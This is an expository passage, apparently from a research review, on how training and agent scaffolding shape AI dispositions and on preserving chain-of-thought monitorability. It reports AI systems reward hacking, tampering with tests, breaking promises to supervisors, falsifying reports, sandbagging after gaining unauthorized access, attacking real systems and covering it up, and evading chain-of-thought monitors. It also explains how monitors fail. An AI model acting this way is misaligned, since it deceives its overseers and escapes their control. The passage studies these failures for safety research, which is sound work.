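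The improvement from the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller model, but that training used only environments designed to teach harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their data to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Agents that reduce measurable failures

AI agents can already find such interventions when the failure is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. They proposed training methods and data, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, and shared their results.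 They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the system rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

Much as in the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of a gap it closed, here the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to improve the geometric mean of the gaps closed, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed 96% of the combined gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy.

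For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them appeared in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. Kutasov and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on cases that resembled their test.

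The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts from their reported results.

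Another experiment was closer to AI systems building their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and it tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its data for that audit, which probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

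Almost all these tests judge models by what they write or do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants better ways to inspect models' internal states, and sees a growing need to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The successes with advice data and unseen benchmarks are stronger evidence than low failure rates on familiar tests, but even they cover only the situations that someone thought to examine.

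## How reinforcement learning and scaffolding change dispositions

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples that someone chose, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its own successful attempts. Graders usually check only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, so training can strengthen unwanted behaviour along with the skill.

Suppose a model repairs programs and 40 of its 100 attempts pass. Half of the passing attempts and a quarter of the failing ones end with an overconfident summary, so 35 of the 100 summaries are overconfident. If training raises the pass rate to 60% and changes nothing else, 40% of the summaries will be overconfident (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25). Overconfidence increases, even though the grader did not evaluate the summaries, because it was more common in passing attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares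 this effect to a passenger catching a ride.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Overconfident summaries don't affect the score in this example, but some other unwanted behaviour raises it. A model that deletes a failing test gets the reward for fixing the code without fixing it. This is called reward hacking, and it can be a narrow habit. For example, a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped but behave well everywhere else.

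*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general disposition, reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's o3, at a late stage of its training, for an odd number. The prompt also reveals that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model satisfies the grader instead of the user. A reward-seeking model might never cheat if its graders were sound, but its good behaviour would depend on those graders.

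A small amount of cheating in the training data can lead a model to cheat more widely after reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes an environment in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The researchers could verify the mathematics separately, so they knew exactly how often a model was rewarded without solving the puzzle. When as little as 1% of the examples used for distillation contained cheating, models learned to cheat, and the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

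### From cheating to wider misalignment

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training environments. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the result, rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had already produced this broad misbehaviour with examples of insecure code, but here it arose from training meant to teach a skill.

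*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the effect in a simple, openly published environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned on separate tests. Making the environment robust to exploits reduced the problem. So did inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits the exploit, so that using it no longer goes against the developer's wishes.

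The success of inoculation prompting suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends on whether the cheating counts as disobedience. But it is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues warn that models trained this way can still generalize badly, and a developer can write a suitable instruction only if they anticipate that the environment might be exploitable.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to inoculate models with synthetic documents instead of a prompt. Tests of the models' beliefs suggested the documents had worked, but reward hacking still made the models more misaligned. The documents even raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. Anthropic has improved behaviour with documents about Claude's constitution, but that doesn't mean documents can protect a model from a faulty grader.

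### Successive stages of one training run

As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares the developer's aims, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect. It is also hard to remove through training, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks whatever its motive.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, dealt with this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on synthetic memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which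 the first and second copies use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure informative when the shares are close to 0 or 1.

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other party shared it, so a helpful model could have looked like a reward-seeker. Stating the preferences in the prompt instead would not have worked well. Given such a prompt, one model chose the users' preference because it suspected a test and expected graders to reward that choice.

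To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

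They then applied the method to four stages of one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they fine-tuned 36 copies and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional EU law all grew during the run. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four evaluations also used in the validation and mixed on the other two.

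Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
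|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a developer tested both models only in settings where honesty seemed to earn the reward, the late model would look more honest, because it broke 9% of its promises there while the early one broke 24%. But the late model behaved far worse when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference at the early stage and a large one at the late stage.

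The comparison is strong evidence that architecture did not cause the change, because the stages of a single run share an architecture and a base model and differ only in the weights that further training produced. Comparing o3 with another company's model would mix differences in network design, pretraining data and post-training. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later stages absorbed the documents better or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the results adequately. Reward-seeking developed while the architecture was fixed, though a model with a different architecture might have learned it faster or slower.

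They found similar results in two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, both of which had learned to edit the files containing their tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

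The o3 evidence still comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to influence its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents and training many times, caution that a null result on a new model could have either cause. The failed replication is nevertheless a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

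Højmark and colleagues also review evidence of reward-seeking from developers' reports on their own recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, including in some episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

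### Which traits spread

To explain why some traits spread during training and others fade, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the strength of a trait in a particular answer, and let T be its average over all the answers a model might give. Let ω be the factor by which one training update changes an answer's probability. Then

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s).

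The trait becomes more common if the answers that contain it gain probability on average. The equation follows from the definitions. Probabilities still add up to one after the update, so the average of ω is 1. The covariance is therefore the average of ω × s, which is the new trait level, minus the average of s, which is the old one. In the repair example, ω is 1.5 for passing attempts and 0.67 for failing ones, and the covariance is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, which is the five-point rise in overconfidence.

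Because the equation is true by definition, a good fit to a training run does not show that anyone can predict which traits will spread. A developer would want to forecast this at the start of training. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the trait later increased or decreased. The paper also simulated several cases with identical reward curves but different links between the trait and good answers. The trait changed differently across these cases, which a developer who watched only the reward could not have detected.

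Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, with the aim of finding which pressures promote misaligned traits. One prediction is that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

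A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit specific to that environment or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each specific habit, and a strategy's odds double with every 100 updates in which it earns reward. If the developer spends 1,200 updates on one environment, both strategies double 12 times and the general one remains 1,000 times rarer. If the developer spreads the same updates evenly over 12 environments, each specific habit doubles once, while the general strategy still doubles 12 times. The general strategy therefore gains on each habit by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, and ends up about twice as common. This assumes that the model tries the general strategy often enough for training to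 reinforce it.

The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of the same idea. In the model, greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. If real training followed such a law, developers could use small runs to estimate when reward-seeking would become dominant in larger ones.

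Van der Weij and colleagues checked their decomposition across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. This supports using it to measure training pressures, but the prediction about variety needs its own test. The o3 results can't provide one because they compare amounts of training, not variety. A direct test would train copies of one base model with equal compute on, say, ten environments and a thousand, then measure reward-seeking in each copy. If the prediction holds, developers will face a trade-off, because varied environments make it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of one grader but may reward it for learning to look for the quirks of any grader.

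### Changes that leave the weights alone

Selection can also change an agent's behaviour through its scaffold. Many agents save records of attempts that earned good feedback and retrieve them for similar tasks. Suppose a programming agent skips the slow tests in 10% of its attempts, and users give top ratings to 90% of those attempts but only 60% of the others. If the agent saves the top-rated attempts and then skips the tests at the rate found among them, each round multiplies the odds of skipping by 1.5. The agent skips the tests in 14% of attempts after one round, 46% after five and 87% after ten, although its weights never change.

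*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls harmful drift of this kind misevolution and examines how it arises through an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. The problems it found include weakening safety behaviour, reward hacking during use, and agents creating and reusing insecure tools. These problems appeared even in agents built on leading models. Adding instructions to the prompt helped somewhat but did not solve them.

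Agents often go wrong by applying a successful experience to the wrong case. In the memory experiments of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents retrieve past successes whose text is similar to the new task. A request to clean up old files on a test server looks much like the same request on a hospital's server, but deleting files before asking is acceptable only on the test server. The study compares the share of unsafe responses with and without the accumulated memory. It also examines tools that agents write themselves or download from online repositories and then reuse on tasks that seem similar.

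Self-modification can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) compares an agent before any self-modification with the same agent after several updates, on tasks that each come with a safety constraint. The agent may drift because it optimizes for success on one task, or because it applies a user's feedback too broadly. For example, a user who complains about too many confirmation requests may mean only the trivial ones, but an agent that saves "do not ask for confirmation" as a standing instruction will also stop asking before it deletes a database.

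A one-off safety check can miss this, because a saved procedure may be harmless where the agent learned it and dangerous elsewhere. Earlier tests generally gave an agent a suspicious file and scored its immediate response. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) instead tests whether a skill that the agent saved itself is unsafe on a later task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that if the agent also changes the criterion it uses to select updates, even a complete record of those updates may not reveal the drift, since each one passed the test in force at the time.

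Drift was already a concern with much older programs. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Today's agents can make such changes far faster than anyone could review them.

Self-modification doesn't always make behaviour worse. For example, Weco's rewritten research agent reward hacked less often than the original. Which behaviours spread depends on which changes the selection process keeps. Weco selected changes using scores the agent couldn't see, a safeguard that is missing when an agent copies whatever pleased the last user.

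Multi-agent systems can also change behaviour. A developer can have one copy of a model write code and another copy approve it. The pair may reject a risky program if the reviewer's instructions emphasize finding security flaws, but release it if they emphasize speed. When agents share notes, one agent can also record a mistaken rule that others then follow.

### Whether a disposition belongs to the model or the system

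Swapping parts of an agent can help locate the source of a behaviour. If an agent stops taking shortcuts when a developer clears its memory, the behaviour depended on the memory. If another model starts taking shortcuts when given the same memory, the memory can carry the behaviour between models. Often the source will be a combination of parts. Suppose two models each take unsafe shortcuts 2% of the time with an empty memory, but when both use the same saved notes, the rate rises to 30% for one and 5% for the other. The notes made shortcuts more frequent, and each model's weights determined by how much.

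Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model may think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A scaffold determines many of the inputs a model receives. Adding automatic test results to an agent's prompt could bring out reward-seeking that was already in the weights, and removing them could hide it without making the model any safer.

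Safety tests therefore need to cover the system as people will use it, including its accumulated memory, to catch what the scaffold adds. They also need to cover the model alone, since a different scaffold would expose tendencies that the current one doesn't. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that blocking an unsafe action usually leaves in place the memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent may try it again.

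A developer who keeps earlier versions of a scaffold can undo drift by restoring one, if someone notices the problem in time. But if the next model is trained on the agent's saved attempts, and even a few of them contain successful cheating, it may learn to cheat, as in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues. Restoring the old scaffold would not remove that habit from the new model's weights.

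## What a fixed architecture protects

Developers learn much of what they know about a model's dispositions by reading its chain of thought. The best argument for restricting architecture is that it could keep this reasoning in text.

### Why written reasoning helps oversight

A current model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to a person writing down their working on a mathematics problem. People can read these notes, and so can a second model that monitors them and flags suspicious passages.

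In one set of experiments, a model wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that existing code would pass. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses this case to show what a monitor can catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

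Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

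A model's chain of thought is informative partly because of how developers train the model. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if a developer rewards only the results of reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. OpenAI did not show users the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought.

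The Forum acknowledges that a monitor of this kind can't catch harm that a model can do without complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing AI companies and outside groups, calls the method a "new and fragile opportunity".

### Opaque serial depth

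Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation steps that a system can carry out without passing through readable text.

Suppose a problem takes 12 such steps, and a 12-layer network uses four layers for each step. The network can do three steps in one pass, so a standard transformer needs four passes and writes down three intermediate results. A monitor can read the results after steps 3, 6 and 9, and then the answer. A recurrent latent design also needs four passes, but it feeds the internal numbers from the end of one pass straight into the start of the next, so the monitor sees only the answer. The standard transformer has an opaque serial depth of 12 layers, and the latent design has a depth of 48.

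The standard transformer stays at 12 no matter how much it writes. Attention lets each token use the internal numbers of earlier tokens, but only those from the layer below, so information moves up one layer each time and soon reaches the top layer. It can return to the bottom layer only as a written token.

Redwood Research counts elementary operations instead of layers, because engineers can disagree about what a layer is in an unusual design. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

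L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, h is how many internal numbers the network keeps for each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 60 layers, h = 8,192 and n = 131,072, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling h raises it only to 5,400. A latent design of the original size that took 1,000 reasoning steps would have a depth of about 5.2 million. The deepest open model with a written chain of thought has a depth of no more than 17,000, so a regulator could easily tell a full latent design from ordinary growth in model size.

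The table gives Redwood Research's assessment of several designs and training methods.

| Design or method | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a written chain of thought | One pass |
| Mamba and DeltaNet, which carry forward a running summary of the text | Moderately higher |
| Looped transformer that repeats the whole network k times per token | k passes |
| COCONUT, which feeds its internal state back in for n reasoning steps | n passes |
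| Diffusion model that repeatedly revises a draft and passes on only text | Not substantially higher |
| Diffusion model that also passes on internal numbers | Much higher |
| Training that packs several written steps into one pass | Unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning that garbles the chain of thought | Unchanged |

The last row follows from how Redwood Research defines readable text. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if the developer hasn't since turned it into a code for some other kind of data. It still counts if people can no longer follow the text after training. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, but the measure can't detect a chain of thought that has become useless.

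The measure has smaller flaws too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because it runs long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Redwood Research considers this score a fault in the definition rather than a sign of danger. A rule that set a maximum depth would need to handle such cases.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and reported to loop through some of its layers, shows that a design can move towards latent reasoning gradually. Hashim reports that Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, far less than the thousandfold increase in the example above. But Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling equals years of growth under the usual designs. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the loop and extending it.

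### Proposals to limit or disclose latent reasoning

Redwood Research proposes that companies report the range of depths across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover prototypes a company never intends to release, because a design is easier to abandon early in its development. An outside evaluator could verify the reports without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to blow the whistle.

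Besides depth, companies would disclose their evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and outside experts would review the unredacted results, for example every six months. Each company would also state in advance what evidence would clear a suspect design, and roughly how much of its research effort goes into such designs. A company could comply with this and still build a latent-reasoning model, but outsiders would have a chance to object before the company came to depend on it.

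Delaney and colleagues see a coordination problem in which every developer might be better off if all kept monitorable architectures, but each might abandon them for fear of losing to a cheaper rival. How strong a remedy developers need depends on the "monitorability tax", the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable compared with the benefit to society. The options range from voluntary agreements through domestic policy to international agreements.

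Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less compute. If the same were true of frontier models, a company that kept the standard design would need 2 to 10 times as much compute for the same performance. A voluntary promise to do so would be hard to keep, although the studies don't show that such savings would last at frontier scale.

However large the tax turns out to be, Delaney and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with each model and governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance. They also want researchers to work out how to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to preserve the current ones fail.

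The Frontier Model Forum prefers, "all else equal", architectures that need a written chain of thought, but only until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computation, provide similar insight. Its brief also advises against training the chain of thought to "look nice", and recommends using monitorability scores to guide decisions about data and algorithms as well as architectures. The industry's own advice is therefore broader than an architecture-only restriction, but it is also weaker, because "all else equal" lets each company decide how much performance to give up.

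### A line on architecture or a required result

Researchers disagree about whether companies should promise not to train latent-reasoning models or promise to keep their models monitorable by whatever means work. Under the second promise, a company might use a model internally only if a monitor reliably caught its sabotage attempts in tests, after researchers had tried to bring out the model's full ability. The monitor could use the chain of thought, the model's internal activity or anything else the company uses in practice.

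A promise about results covers every cause of lost monitorability, including training that garbles the text. It also allows a latent design if interpretability tools become good enough to replace written reasoning. If a model fails, the company can improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem. Clear test results might also persuade a company to drop a design when a theoretical worry would not.

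The main argument for drawing the line at architecture is that a company can use opaque serial depth to check whether a design complies before paying for a training run. It tests monitorability after that run, when its staff have worked on the model for months. The results will often be ambiguous, since people can dispute how hard the testers tried or how closely the test resembles real use, and everyone involved will have a reason to read them favourably. Going back to the old architecture at that stage means training again from the beginning.

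Tests might also show the damage too late. Suppose the amount of work a model can do without writing anything down grows by 20% per generation with the standard design and by 60% with a new one. The first model with the new design could do only a third more than a standard model of the same generation, and a noisy test could miss that difference. The fourth could do 3.2 times as much, and by then the company's products and tools might all depend on the new design.

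Another argument is that sabotage tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. A person reading a chain of thought can come across a plan nobody anticipated.

These arguments are convincing about full latent reasoning, which is an abrupt change and easy to define. They are less convincing about gradual losses of monitorability, which can happen without breaking an architectural rule. Companies could make both promises. The architectural promise would make them less dependent on monitorability tests, which would still cover losses that the rule misses.

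### Losing monitorability without changing the architecture

Training alone could make the standard transformer in the 12-step example harder to monitor. If better training data taught it to do each step with two layers instead of four, it would finish six steps in one pass and write down one intermediate result instead of three. Its opaque serial depth would still be 12. That depth limits how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but a model with better weights can do more within the limit.

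Real models seem to be changing in this way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

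draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Successive models can differ in size and design too, so a correlation across them can't isolate the effect of better data. Still, better data is one of the main ways to lower perplexity, and an architecture-only restriction leaves it free.

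The effect of reinforcement learning appears to have changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought and that more post-training made them worse at it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A reassuring result from one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if both follow the same architectural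 rule.

Researchers disagree about how much Astra's loop contributed to the decline. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the chain of thought, none of them architectural: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them smarter without written reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth. If Pachocki is right, a ban on loops would have prevented little of the decline. The best way to settle this would be to train a version of Astra on the same data without the loop and compare the two.

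Training directly on the chain of thought can do more damage. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small run that included such training. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

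Over the same run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks a monitor could read about would have fallen from 89 to 80, so a developer who counted only the visible hacks would have concluded that the model was improving slightly.

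Small amounts of such pressure may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It would still expect enough pressure of this kind to cause damage. Redwood Research, in an outside assessment titled *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

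Redwood Research suspects that distillation could also pass some of the dangers of a latent-reasoning model to a model with a standard design that learns from its outputs. It wants companies to disclose when they train models this way. A restriction that covered only the finished model's architecture would allow this training.

Training can also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought lets the observer predict which it is with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty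 remain, so the chain of thought has provided 0.53 bits of information.

The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. Developers of frontier models don't yet know whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning. Redwood Research expects this kind of repair to be easier if models keep a low opaque serial depth. That is a good reason to restrict architecture, although the restriction can't keep chains of thought informative by itself.

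### Whether safety tools survive retraining

Some safety tools read a model's internal numbers instead of its text. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that a developer fits to those numbers, for example to predict whether the model is about to give an unsafe answer. These tools depend on the model's weights as well as its architecture.

A developer can't expect a probe built for one network to work on another just because they share an architecture. Suppose a network has a layer with two units, and a probe reads the first, which becomes active before a false claim. If someone swaps the two units along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the probe now reads the wrong unit. Similarly, there is no reason to expect two networks pretrained from different random weights to store the same information in the same place.

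A probe built for an old model is more likely to work on a new one that starts from the old one's weights, because much of the internal organization may survive. A common kind of probe measures a signal along one direction in the model's activations. If further training turns that direction by an angle θ and leaves the strength of the signal unchanged, the old probe picks up a fraction cos θ of it. That is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90. How far real training turns these directions has to be measured, and it probably differs between a short fine-tuning run and months of reinforcement learning.

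Bakker and Anwar found that the extra training they gave models helped both probes and chain-of-thought monitors predict unsafe responses, provided the models' chains of thought had not been degraded. Further training can therefore make a model's internals easier to interpret. To test whether a probe still works after retraining, a developer would fit it to one version of a model, leave it unchanged and measure its accuracy on each later version.

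A fixed architecture makes such tools easier to repair. The layers keep their sizes and connections, so a developer can refit a probe with the same software and new labelled examples. A new architecture may need new methods. Researchers at Google DeepMind could often interpret the internal numbers that DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, passes between its steps. But Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and predicts that they will work less well on larger models.

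Chain-of-thought monitors are easier to reuse than probes because they read ordinary language. A developer can apply the same monitor to a retrained model, or to one with a different architecture, as long as the model still reasons in text. But when a probe breaks or a chain of thought stops being informative, the tool raises fewer alarms, which can look like an improvement in behaviour. A developer can distinguish this from a real improvement only by testing the tool on cases of misbehaviour already confirmed by another source.

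## Whether restricting architecture alone constrains the changes that matter for safety

A restriction on architecture alone would be sufficient if every AI system that complied were safe enough to build and use. The argument that it is insufficient has three premises.

1. AI systems can reach dangerous levels of capability within approved architectures.
2. A model's dispositions depend mainly on its data and training, which the restriction leaves free.
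3. The oversight tools that a fixed architecture keeps valid do not reliably catch the resulting changes.

If all three are true, a developer can follow the rule and still build a capable model with bad dispositions that nobody has noticed. The argument needs all three because a weak model with bad dispositions can't do much harm, a capable model with good dispositions would rarely try to, and a developer who noticed bad dispositions in time could withdraw the model. The premises show that a dangerous model is possible under the rule, but not how likely it is.

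### Dangerous capability within approved designs

A list adopted now would presumably include the designs already in use, and OpenAI models that predate the looped Astra design have attacked a real company's systems. The capability premise therefore seems true today for hacking. It is less certain for more advanced capabilities, such as those of an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into such a system fairly efficiently.

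That is a forecast, but OpenAI's published losses give it some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The network design may still have changed, since OpenAI may have used better designs to make its models cheaper instead of better at prediction.

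Defenders of the restriction can argue that small experiments understate how much architecture contributes. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one at 10²⁰ training operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a dangerous capability depends on such a design, an architecture freeze could prevent developers from reaching that capability.

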